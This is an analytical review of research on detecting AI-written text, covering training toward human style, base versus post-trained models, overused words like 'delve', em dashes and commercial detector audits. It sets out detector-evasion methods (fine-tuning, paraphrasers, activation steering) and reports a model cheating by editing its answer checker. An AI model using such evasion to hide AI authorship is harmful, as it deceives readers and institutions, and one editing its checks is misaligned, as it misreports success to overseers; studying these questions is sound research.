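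*Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) used DPO to move models towards the style of human writing and then tested them with existing detectors. The detectors' performance fell by 5 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the type of text. At a 5% false positive rate, the share of AI texts that MAGE detected fell from 99% to less than 20%. This makes human writing a promising training target, but the detectors weren't updated, so the result doesn't show whether training removed the detectable differences or replaced them with new ones.

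Other methods train an explicit discriminator alongside the model. In *GLARE* (2026), a discriminator learns to rank the real continuation of a meeting above several written by the current model, and its scores serve as the reward. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) explains that the discriminator has to keep learning because one fitted only to the initial model can keep rewarding cues that no longer separate the current model's answers from the reference answers.

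GPT-5.1 wrote the reference answers in Wiliński and colleagues' main experiment, despite the paper's title. Their discriminator is a logistic regression on eight numbers that describe an answer's helpfulness, harmlessness, topics and length. After ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, an AI judge preferred the model to its original version in 79.0% of decided comparisons. Further training against the discriminator raised this to 85.8%, while using a DPO stage similar to one round of SPIN instead raised it to 82.0%.

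These are gains in quality and provide little evidence about detectability. A discriminator that receives only eight numbers can't correct anything those numbers leave out, such as an overused word. Jung and Keuper's spectral discriminator for images had a similar limitation because it received only the power curve.

### How a learning discriminator prevents overshoot

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) combined a discriminator with a separate test of whether the output succeeds at its task. The reward is zero if the output fails the test. Otherwise it is D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a reference answer rather than the model's.

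Their analysis gives an exact account of what a retrained discriminator rewards. Write p(x) and q(x) for the probability of an output x among the reference answers and the model's answers, as before. If the discriminator is always the best possible one, the average value of D over the model's outputs is

1/2 − Δ/4,

where Δ is the sum of (p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x)) over all outputs. Δ is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the average can't exceed one half, and the model reaches one half only by matching the reference answers exactly.

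If the overused word appears in 1% of human documents and 10% of the model's, the model's average reward is about 0.481. If the discriminator stays fixed, dropping the word entirely raises the reward to 0.524, more than the model would get for matching human use. If the discriminator adapts, dropping the word gives a reward of only 0.497, while using it in 1% of documents gives 0.5. Retraining the discriminator therefore removes the incentive to use the word less often than humans do, at least when the discriminator is ideal.

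One of Damani and colleagues' experiments fits this account. Their model had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could cheat by editing the file that checked its answers. Cheating began to spread early in training, then fell to a final rate of 1%. They suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise cheating as typical of the model, which made cheating unrewarding. Without the discriminator, the rate stayed above 96% at every strength of KL penalty they tried, probably because a cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens of an honest one. The reference answers came from another AI model, so the experiment is evidence about the method and not about human writing.

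The human writing was stories from Reddit. As the task test, an AI judge compared each generated story with a human one. Training on the judge alone made more than half of the model's stories ominous in tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories. Adding the discriminator kept tone, pacing and similar features much closer to their human frequencies. Training on both raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, according to a different judge. Training on the judge alone raised it slightly more.

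But Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator only short descriptions of the stories' plot, style and tone, which another language model had written. When they gave it the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung back and forth during training. The descriptions solved this problem by hiding superficial differences, but they also hid most of the exact wording, which ordinary detectors measure. Training could therefore make the distribution of plots and moods more human without changing the word-level patterns that mark the text as AI-written.

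Damani and colleagues also had to stop the discriminator from becoming too strong, so they updated it only when its accuracy on the model's latest outputs fell below 80%. On equal numbers of human and AI texts, 80% accuracy is an advantage of 60 percentage points, so the discriminator can remain far better than guessing without learning anything new. They also kept training it on older outputs, because a discriminator trained only on recent ones may stop detecting a signature that has disappeared from them, and the signature can then return.

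In Goodfellow and colleagues' theory, adversarial training ends when the discriminator can do no better than guess. Both experiments stopped for other reasons. Damani and colleagues stopped after one pass through the training prompts, and Hu and colleagues stopped when their detector no longer improved.

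## Models before and after post-training: where the detectable style comes from

Cao and Vempala's theorem implies that next-token training should leave few differences between a model's text and the human text it learned from. Yet assistants built on such models are easy to detect. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that detectors almost always caught AI text written from a basic prompt. Post-training is the most obvious possible cause, because it replaces the next-token loss with other goals. Researchers can test this by comparing a base model with the assistant its developer made from it.

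### Base models that pass as human

In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models continue passages from their first sentences. They used 256 human-written passages and 256 AI-generated ones, from sources such as news, books and research abstracts. The commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram then scored only the continuations.

When the base version of Llama-3-8B continued human-written openings, GPTZero gave the continuations an average human probability of 96.7%, and Pangram gave them 98.8%. Continuations by the instruct version, which has had post-training, received 30.3% and 17.1%. The gaps were similar with AI-written openings and for another open model, Qwen3-8B. Xu and colleagues conclude that current detectors mostly detect traces of instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, rather than machine-written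 text in general. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026) reports a smaller test of the newer Pangram 4, with 30 prompts per model. The detector flagged larger base models less often, from 8 of 30 continuations for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 to 1 of 30 for the 32-billion-parameter version.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap under tighter controls. The researchers had models continue human-written openings in five kinds of writing, and kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

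One problem with this comparison is that the base models received plain text to continue, while the assistants received a chat prompt. When Anand and colleagues gave both versions of three models the same plain text, detectors still flagged the assistants' text more often, by 31 to 90 percentage points. The prompt format therefore explains some of the gap but far from all of it.

### A detector trained on base-model text

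Basani and Chen (2025) obtained a seemingly opposite result in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*. Their detector, DivEye, uses GPT-2 to calculate each token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. It then computes nine statistics, including how much surprisal varies and how abruptly it changes from one token to the next. The idea is that people mix predictable stretches with sudden surprises more than models do. A small classifier learns to separate human from AI text from these statistics alone.

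Basani and Chen tested DivEye on eight versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developer released checkpoints from each stage of training. DivEye's accuracy was 97.3% on the base model and reached 100% on some post-trained versions, so the base model was already easy to detect and post-training made detection slightly easier.

The two studies differ mainly in the detectors' training data. Basani and Chen trained DivEye on three quarters of the texts from all eight versions, including the base model, and tested it on the rest. Xu and colleagues used finished commercial detectors. The findings are compatible, because Xu and colleagues showed that two particular detectors fail on base-model text, while Basani and Chen showed that this text still has a signature that a detector can learn from examples.

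Other differences may have contributed. Basani and Chen generated text at a range of sampling settings, some of which make a model favour its most likely words, and this would produce unusually predictable text. They also used a newer model, OLMo-3 rather than Llama-3. Dhingra and Pruthi point out that developers now train base models on large amounts of synthetic text, which makes base models less distinct from post-trained ones. Dhingra and Pruthi suspect this is why Pangram 4 flagged Qwen3-8B more than any other base model they tried.

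DivEye's success also suggests a rival explanation for Xu and colleagues' result. Base-model text may pass as human because it lies outside the detectors' training data, rather than because it is especially human. A detector that has learned what assistants sound like may classify everything else as human. Dhingra and Pruthi report that Pangram treats base-model text as out of scope in its technical documentation. Cao, Tu and colleagues' image detector likewise failed on unfamiliar generators.

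This would also explain why, in Nicks and colleagues' tests, Originality easily detected text from the base model Llama-2 while GPTZero did barely better than chance. The text clearly differed from human writing, but GPTZero wasn't measuring the difference.

But the rival explanation can't fully explain the difference, because post-trained models are also further from human writing than base models are on measures that don't use a detector. For each word in a text, Anand and colleagues found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in a large collection of text from before 2023. The average run was longest in human writing, shorter in base model output and shortest in assistant output, for all five kinds of writing. The human average may be somewhat inflated, since the collection could contain the documents that the human passages came from. That wouldn't affect the comparison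 between base models and assistants, although a base model that recites its training data would also produce long runs.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, language models also use present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at two to five times the human rate. The paper found that grammatical differences from human text are largest in instruction-tuned models.

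Both explanations are probably partly right. Base models have a signature of their own, which some commercial detectors miss because they haven't learned it, and post-training adds another that those detectors recognize well. A cleaner test would be to train the same kind of detector separately on text from base models and text from post-trained models, then compare the results. Basani and Chen's experiment comes close, but its accuracies of 97% to 100% leave almost no room for post-training to make a visible difference.

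### Removing the style from inside the model

Anand and colleagues also looked for the added signature inside the models. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. For a given layer, they averaged these lists over the tokens an assistant wrote, did the same for its base model, and subtracted the base model's average from the assistant's. They then scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction v, which points from the base model's average to the assistant's.

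Their method, PASTA, removes this direction while the assistant is writing. It replaces each internal list x with

x − (x · v)v,

where x · v measures how far x extends along v. If v happened to coincide with a single number in the list, this would set that number to zero and leave the others alone. The model's weights stay the same, and 25 example prompts are enough to estimate v. Anand and colleagues tried the directions from different layers, kept the one that lowered Pangram's flagging rate most, and tested it on 500 new prompts.

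For seven of the 11 assistants, the share of texts that Pangram flagged fell by between 73 and 98 percentage points. (The paper's text gives the number of assistants as eight, but its results table shows seven.) For Gemma-2-9B, the share fell from 100% to 2%. In a separate test on four models, removing the most effective of five random directions lowered the share by at most 1.6 points, while removing the PASTA direction lowered it by at least 69.8.

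The direction was chosen partly with Pangram, so Pangram's figures probably overstate the method's effect. The effect was smaller on detectors that were not used to choose the direction. On Gemma-2-9B, the flagging rate fell by 21 points for Binoculars and 46 for ImBD, another detector. These drops are still substantial, so PASTA is unlikely to be exploiting only a quirk of Pangram.

PASTA hardly worked on two assistants, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, where Pangram's rate fell by about 6 points and Binoculars' rate went up. Tulu-3-8B has the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for which Pangram's rate fell by 73 points, so the difference between the two must come from post-training. Some post-training recipes apparently concentrate much of the detectable style in one direction, while others spread it out or encode it in a way that subtraction can't remove. Anand and colleagues compared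 only finished models, so they can't say which part of post-training is responsible.

The removed direction also contributes to the quality of an assistant's writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged texts from base models, assistants, and assistants with the direction removed. Removal eliminated about 45% of the assistants' advantage over their base models in fluency and about 26% of their advantage in relevance. The five models tested included Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, where removal had barely affected detection, so the loss in quality may be larger for the models where it affected detection more.

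Some of the fall in detection could therefore come from worse writing, as it did when Nicks and colleagues trained too hard against GPTZero. But removing only a quarter of the component along v greatly lowered the flagging rate, and stronger removal did progressively more damage to the text. This suggests that most of the detectable style can be removed before the quality suffers.

### Words that raters prefer

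None of this explains why post-training would produce that style. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether it comes from the people who rate answers during training. They first had the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) each write the second half of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, given the first half. The verb "underscore" appeared 4 times per million words in the base model's text and 125 times in the instruct model's.

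The instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did. All but one of these words were also significantly more common in the instruct model's output than in the real second halves of the abstracts. Post-training therefore appears to have introduced or greatly amplified this overuse.

Post-training has several stages, though, so Juzek and Ward ran an experiment on preferences alone. They had the instruct model write hundreds of abstracts from the same keywords, and picked pairs of nearly equal length in which one version had many of the overused words and the other had few. They left out abstracts containing the most notorious words, such as "realm", because readers might recognise them as signs of AI. They recruited 400 people to choose between the versions, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workforce that AI companies often hire for this task. After excluding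 careless participants, they had 4,039 choices, of which 52.4% favoured the version with more of the overused words.

A preference this slight can still have a large effect. In most reward models, the difference between two answers' scores equals the log odds that people prefer the first to the second. In the earlier example of the overused word, a score advantage of 2.4β raised the word from 1% of documents to 10%. If β is 0.1, that advantage corresponds to a preference of only 56%. A preference of 52.4% would raise the word to about 2.6% of documents in one round of training, and to about 15% after three rounds if each round's KL penalty measures drift only from the previous round's model.

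This calculation assigns the whole preference to a single word, but Juzek and Ward's abstracts differed in many words, so the effect of each would be smaller. A more serious problem with the 52.4% is that their main statistical test treats all the choices as independent, although each participant made as many as 20 of them. They also ran a regression that allows for differences among participants and among pairs, but they tested its estimate against 0% when the relevant comparison is 50%. From the figures they give, the 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 55%, so the experiment doesn't rule out that people had no preference.

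The word counts are good evidence that the overuse comes from post-training, but the experiment is only suggestive evidence that raters' tastes are the reason. Juzek and Ward think raters who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality, which seems reasonable but is untested. The evidence is more direct for images, which Ye and colleagues made slightly easier to detect by training on models of human preference.

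### Training on human writing itself

If post-training adds the detectable style as a side effect of rewarding other things, then further training on human text should remove much of it, even without using a detector. Xu and colleagues report that continued training on the kind of text base models learn from was enough to restore human-like detector scores.

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, ran a more demanding test with social media posts. They fine-tuned four chat models, including GPT-4o, on up to 2,000 real tweets from 2019. Fine-tuning took ten minutes to three hours per model and cost at most $26. They then gave each model short descriptions of a topic and an opinion, taken from 11,000 human tweets on controversial subjects such as Brexit and abortion, and had it write a tweet from each description. For each model, they also retrained a RoBERTa detector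 on that model's tweets.

The retrained detector identified tweets from the ordinary GPT-4o with 99.9% accuracy. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned, a newly retrained detector reached only 71.6%. GPTZero, used without retraining, fell from 94.5% to 49.4%, where guessing would give 50%. People's accuracy, already low at 61.2%, fell to 53.9%.

GPTZero's failure could mean only that the signature had changed. The retrained detector's decline is much stronger evidence that the signature had weakened, because that detector had the chance to learn whatever was new about the fine-tuned model's tweets. On equal numbers of human and AI tweets, its advantage fell from about 100 percentage points to 43.

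Fine-tuning didn't remove every difference. A detector trained on the ordinary GPT-4o's tweets did no better than guessing on the fine-tuned model's, so the remaining 43 points came from differences that detector hadn't learned to use. A detector trained on tweets from a sister model, fine-tuned on 800 tweets instead of 2,000, did almost as well as one trained on the fine-tuned model's own tweets, which suggests that the remaining signature isn't unique to one training run. Detection would also be more accurate with several tweets from one account. A majority vote over 25 tweets would be right about 99% of the time if the detector's errors are independent and equally common on human and AI tweets.

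Much of the detectable difference that fine-tuning removed was probably a mismatch of genre. The ordinary GPT-4o used so many emojis that counting them would have given an AUROC of about 0.96, and it rarely mentioned other users or included links. After fine-tuning, the emoji count was almost useless for detection. Hashtags went from too common to too rare, even though no detector penalized them during training. A likely reason is that the model was trained on 2019 tweets about random topics, while the human tweets in the test came from people arguing about subjects like #MeToo, who use hashtags more.

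Training a model to imitate human writing can be a better way to evade detectors than training against them. Xu and colleagues lightly fine-tuned base models on 11,757 pairs of texts to turn AI paraphrases back into the original human passages, without using detector scores. Against GPTZero and Pangram, the resulting paraphrasers balanced evasion and preserved meaning better than Ranganath and Ramesh achieved by training against open detectors. The paraphrasers still had to rewrite a text repeatedly to get high human scores, and the meaning drifted further with each round.

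Given these results, the fact that assistants are still easy to detect isn't evidence that their signature would resist an attempt to remove it. Developers have rewarded answers for being helpful and well liked, and a signature can survive any amount of training that doesn't reward resemblance to people. When Dawkins and colleagues did reward resemblance, they removed more than half of the detector's advantage with a few thousand tweets and an ordinary fine-tuning service.

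It is less clear that a developer could do the same for a general assistant without giving up much of what users want. A model that writes tweets doesn't have to explain a tax form or follow detailed instructions, and Dawkins and colleagues didn't test whether their fine-tuned models still could. In Anand and colleagues' comparisons, the judge rated the assistant's text more relevant than the base model's 97% of the time. Some of the detectable style may be inseparable from that improvement, since few people answer questions in complete, orderly paragraphs.

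## Word frequencies in published writing after the telltale words became known

Post-training leads assistants to overuse certain words, and in early 2024 researchers began publishing lists of them. Anyone who used a chatbot to polish a paper could then search the result for words like "delve" or "intricate" and delete them. Developers could use the same lists to adjust their models. Published writing is therefore a natural experiment in what happens to a signature once it becomes public, although there is no control group in which the words stayed secret.

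### Counting excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic. For each word, they calculated the share of biomedical abstracts in PubMed that contained it each year. They extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to estimate how common the word would have been in 2024 without chatbots, and compared this with its actual frequency. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. For common words, the difference between actual and expected frequency is more informative than the ratio. "Potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected, which is tens of thousands of abstracts a year.

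The words that surged in 2024 were almost all style words, mostly verbs and adjectives, that could appear in a paper on any subject. Earlier surges, such as "Ebola" in 2015 and "Zika" in 2017, came from new subjects. In the published version, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak and colleagues concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts.

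The frequency of a single word can set a minimum estimate of AI use. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimated that 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025 would have contained the word "these" without AI, while 50% did. Even if AI put "these" into every abstract it edited, a third of those abstracts would have contained the word anyway, so AI must have edited at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of all abstracts. By counting texts that contained any of a large set of marker words, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that AI had helped with 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers by that month.

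These estimates assume that people's own vocabulary stayed on its earlier trend. It may not have, since *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that words such as "delve" and "meticulous" have also become more common in spontaneous speech. The estimates are too high if people copy AI's vocabulary and too low if they avoid it. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger, but expect both to be small compared with the effect of AI editing.

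### The fall of "delve"

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv from 2018 to 2024. They tracked nine words, including "intricate", "pivotal" and "commendable", that Weixin Liang and colleagues had linked to AI in two studies from March and April 2024. The average frequency of these words began to fall in April 2024, and "delve" fell at about the same time. But "significant", which Geng and Trotta had themselves linked to ChatGPT that spring, kept rising.

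Geng and Trotta think the words declined mainly because they had acquired a bad reputation, so authors removed them or chose versions without them. Christoph Leiter and colleagues, who in December 2024 had noticed that "delve" was declining, thought the likely cause was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and which might use different words. Geng and Trotta reply that the drop began in April, before that release. An author can delete a word on the day of submission, but a new model affects abstracts only after authors have switched to it and written something with it, so a drop caused by GPT-4o would have come some time after May.

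This is a good argument against GPT-4o as the trigger. It is weaker against changes to models in general, because developers also update existing models between major releases. It also applies only to the beginning of the decline. Authors could have started the decline, and GPT-4o and its successors could have continued it.

The contrast with "significant" is also inconclusive. Geng and Trotta suggest that authors did not avoid the word because it is too ordinary to arouse suspicion and because fewer people had read the study that named it. By about January 2025, that study had 11 citations, while Liang and colleagues' two had 87 and 58. Either reason alone could explain the contrast, so a better comparison would use words that researchers had publicised about equally.

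For *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms associated with AI. The table shows the share of articles containing each of eight of these terms, all of which researchers had identified by the end of 2024. The terms are listed from least to most common in 2021.

| Word | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
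|---|---|---|---|
| commendable | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| showcasing | 0.2% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| meticulous | 0.4% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| delve | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| underscores | 0.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| pivotal | 5.2% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| innovative | 9.6% | 19.1% | 20.7% |

Most of the table fits the idea that authors remove words that look odd. Five of the six rarer words fell in 2025, while the two that were already fairly common did not. The exception is "underscores", which kept rising steeply even though it was rare before ChatGPT and Kobak and colleagues had named it, alongside "delves" and "showcasing", as one of the most overused words in biomedical abstracts. Perhaps it never became notorious outside the research literature. Or perhaps newer models still overuse it but no longer overuse "delve", in which case changes in the models explain part of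 the pattern.

Authors probably check an abstract more carefully than the rest of the paper, so if they are the ones removing the words, abstracts should change more. This happened between 2024 and 2025, when 45 of the 80 terms became less common in abstracts, compared with 30 in full texts. The share of abstracts containing "intricate" fell by about half, from 1.3% to 0.6%, while the share of full texts containing it fell by only a fifth. "Crucial" became less common in abstracts and slightly more common in full texts.

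A change in the models could also produce some of this difference. If a model uses a word three times in a long paper and its successor uses it once, the paper still counts as containing the word. Kousha and Thelwall (2025) found in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* that such repetition has become much more common, with the share of biomedical papers using a form of "underscore" six or more times growing more than a hundredfold since 2022. The comparison therefore supports the editing explanation but doesn't rule out a change in the models.

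The two explanations are also hard to separate because publicity can affect the models indirectly. If raters once took certain words as a sign of quality, as *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) suggests, they may mark the same words down after learning that chatbots overuse them. Training on their preferences would then make the words rarer in model output, even if no developer intended it. Thelwall and Kousha say that authors may have become more careful or switched to different models, or that developers may have changed existing models, deliberately or by accident. Their yearly counts can't show how much each contributed.

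Word counts also can't show how a single paper was written. If a paper doesn't contain "delve", its author may have deleted the word, used a model that didn't produce it, or written the paper without AI. Authors can also ask a model to avoid certain words. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", the words became less common but didn't disappear.

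To the extent that authors caused the decline, it isn't an example of training against a detector. An author who deletes "delve" changes one paper, but the model is just as likely to use the word for the next person. Such edits affect only published text, and only the features that authors recognise. In Nicks and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training on the detector's scores changed the model itself, including many features of its output that no person had picked out.

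### The words that stayed

"Delve" is famous partly because its rise and fall is unusual. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for such patterns without starting from a list of suspected AI words. They took the 20,000 most common English words and combined different forms of the same word, which left 14,484 dictionary forms. They then fitted a trend to each form's yearly frequency in 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025, allowing the slope to change in 2022.

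After 2022, 796 words surged and remained at a higher level, 199 declined, and only 71 rose and then fell, as "delve" did. The surging words include "establish" and "emphasize", which few readers would find suspicious. The declining words are mostly short and plain, such as "good", "show" and "happen". An author would have to notice that these were missing to put them back, which is much harder than spotting a strange word. Geng and Trotta found a similar decline in "is" and "are".

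Some of the 796 words probably surged for reasons unrelated to AI, and others may still fall, since the data cover only three years after the change in slope. Only four of Thelwall and Kousha's 80 terms became less common in 2024, compared with 30 in 2025, which suggests that more words are starting to fall. However, the 30 include "thus", "moreover" and "furthermore", which had been declining for years, and many of the rest are forms of the same few words, such as "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving".

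The words that fell were also mostly rare, and few of them returned to their old level. In 2025, "delve" still appeared in more than four times as many articles as in 2021. Even at its peak it appeared in fewer than 5% of articles, whereas "enhance" rose from 28% in 2021 to 65% in 2025. A detector that looked only for "delve" would have caught less than half as many articles after a year, but the drop would barely have affected one that counted many words.

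Holzwarth and colleagues applied the excess-word method using 379 marker words that they and others had identified in earlier work. Almost all of the words were more common in 2025 than in 2022, and the estimate of AI use in abstracts rose from 31% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. Publicity evidently didn't lead authors to remove most of these words, though the estimates might have been even higher without it.

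Careful editing may explain some of the differences between countries in estimated AI use. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 37% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries showed AI use in 2025, compared with 72% of papers from the rest of the world. People who write in a second language have more reason to use AI. But Kobak and colleagues had pointed out that native speakers may also be better at noticing and removing unnatural words, which would make their AI use harder to detect.

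All of these methods need a great deal of text. As in Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem, a difference too small to identify one text can be obvious in a large collection. Geng and Trotta also ran the Binoculars detector on abstracts from the first 1,000 papers posted each year from 2018 to 2025. Its average score didn't change over time, even though the word counts clearly did. It also gave similar scores to abstracts before and after GPT-4o-mini revised them, so it may be insensitive to light editing.

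### The em dash

Publicity does not reliably suppress a sign of AI writing. The em dash is probably the best-known sign, yet it became much more common in scientific preprints. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, examined the Discussion sections of 69,632 medical preprints. The share containing at least one em dash was about 4% each year from 2020 to 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. It was 20.9% in the first four months of 2026, so the growth had at least slowed.

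Czuma fixed the analysis plan in advance and included tests that could have undermined the result. There was no upward trend before ChatGPT, and em dashes hardly increased in Acknowledgments, where authors have little reason to use AI. In 2025, 32% of the preprints that declared AI assistance had an em dash in the Discussion, compared with 20% of the others. This is good evidence that AI contributed to the rise, though many people use em dashes without AI. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found a similar rise outside science, with em dashes becoming more than twice as frequent in US congressional press releases in 2025, but it did not identify a cause.

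OpenAI also responded to the em dash, a habit people had identified in ChatGPT's writing. On November 14, 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now follow custom instructions to avoid em dashes, which apply to all of a user's chats. Digital Trends quoted his post calling the change a "small-but-happy win". Gizmodo pointed out that the change did not fix the model's output in general, and that some users were still getting em dashes despite the instruction.

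A setting like this removes the signature for people who ask but leaves it in most of the model's output. Many of those people presumably don't want readers to know that they used AI. The em dash could therefore remain common in AI text overall while becoming useless for catching anyone who is trying to hide their use of AI.

Later OpenAI models seem to use fewer em dashes even without being told to. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, had 12 models write essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics, in most cases ten each. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, and the newer GPT-5.4 used 1.4. In a separate test, Freeburg told both models not to use any. GPT-4.1 still used 3.9 per 1,000 words, while GPT-5.4 used none.

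Freeburg takes the drop to mean that OpenAI had identified the habit and corrected it. That is plausible after Altman's announcement, but whether the change was deliberate can't be determined from the essays. GPT-5.4 also stopped adding headings, bullet points and bold text to its essays, so the em dashes may have disappeared as part of a broader change in style. Other developers' models varied widely, from 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to none for two of Meta's Llama models.

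It is also unclear whether other habits replaced the em dash, because Freeburg counted em dashes and formatting but not the colons, semicolons or shorter sentences that a model might use instead. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 em dashes per 1,000 words and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. GPT-5.4's rate is within that range but below the average, so a reader who treats em dashes as a sign of AI would now tend to find its essays more human than the ones people wrote.

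## Commercial detectors facing successive generations of models

Commercial detectors combine many features, and their makers retrain them as new models appear. A detector that counted only em dashes would catch few essays by GPT-5.4, which hardly uses them. Much now depends on how well commercial detectors keep up with new models. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Pangram has partnerships with the newsletter platform Substack and with NewsGuard, which rates news outlets. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one of its 2026 tracks with Pangram and rejected 178 submissions without review, 18.4% of the track.

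Detectors that nobody updates have clearly become less accurate on newer models. In Nicks and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-2-era RoBERTa-base detector had an AUROC of 0.78 on text from Llama-2. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested a similar detector on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Claude models. Its AUROC averaged 0.56 over 24 combinations of model and genre, barely better than guessing. The two studies used different texts, so comparing their results only roughly measures the decline. It is harder to say whether detectors that companies keep retraining have also become less accurate.

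### How companies keep a detector current

A detector company starts with documents that people wrote before chatbots became common. For each one, it has an AI model write a counterpart with similar content, called a mirror. The pairing keeps the detector from relying on irrelevant differences, such as subject or genre. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes Pangram as a neural network that learns from such closely matched pairs.

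The next step, hard-negative mining, reduces false positives. Pangram runs the detector on many more human documents, adds the ones that were flagged or nearly flagged to the training data, and retrains. Epoch AI notes that Pangram credits its low false positive rate to repeating this step.

When a new model comes out, Pangram generates mirrors with it and retrains its detector. It can deal with humanizers the same way, by running AI text through them and labelling the results as AI. The company says it audited 19 humanizers and added humanized text to its training data, which raised the share of such text it caught from 73% to 94%.

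This is the detector's half of adversarial training. People the company doesn't control carry out the other half, and they can query the current detector as often as they like while the company collects data for the next one. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) argue in *Hitting a Moving Target* that having to move first puts the detector at a lasting disadvantage.

### Independent audits

Jabarian and Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in genres ranging from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four AI models write counterparts. Pangram's AUROC was at least 0.9979 for every model and genre, and it produced almost no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages. GPTZero's lowest AUROC was 0.96. Jabarian and Imas also ran AI text through the humanizer StealthGPT. Pangram still missed very little of it, while GPTZero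 and Originality missed more.

The design favoured the detectors in one respect, because the AI passages were rewritten versions of the human ones, much like the mirrors that companies use for training. Ren and colleagues point out that detection is nearly perfect when the test resembles the training data. Jabarian and Imas didn't expect their results to last, and they recommended regular public audits, similar to the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

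Epoch AI later audited the detector versions available in June 2026, using text from three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 495 passages by 99 published bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. For each author, each model wrote one passage from a prompt of a few words, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog, and another after reading five of the author's passages and being told to imitate the style. The table shows the share of passages that each detector got wrong.

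| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text, wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI text from a plain prompt, missed | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| AI text imitating an author, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| – fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| – blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| – scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Pangram missed none of the 297 plainly prompted passages, so its true miss rate on such text was probably below about 1%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found, in a smaller check, that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. So up-to-date detectors were about as accurate on ordinary AI writing in 2026 as in 2025, although the models producing it were newer.

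The imitations came from the same models and covered the same topics, so the extra misses must be due to the prompt. Nobody had trained the models to evade detection. Detectors evidently measure, in part, a model's default voice, and five samples of someone else's writing are sometimes enough to change it. The effect was largest for Gemini's scientific writing, where Pangram missed 16 of 33 passages. Epoch AI counted "Mixed" verdicts as misses, and counting them as catches would lower Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%.

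Training a model on an author's work seems to help its text evade detection much more than prompting does. Ren and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which Pangram detected only 3% of the text from models fine-tuned to match a particular author's style. This fits Dawkins and colleagues' results with models fine-tuned on tweets.

### Pangram's own record

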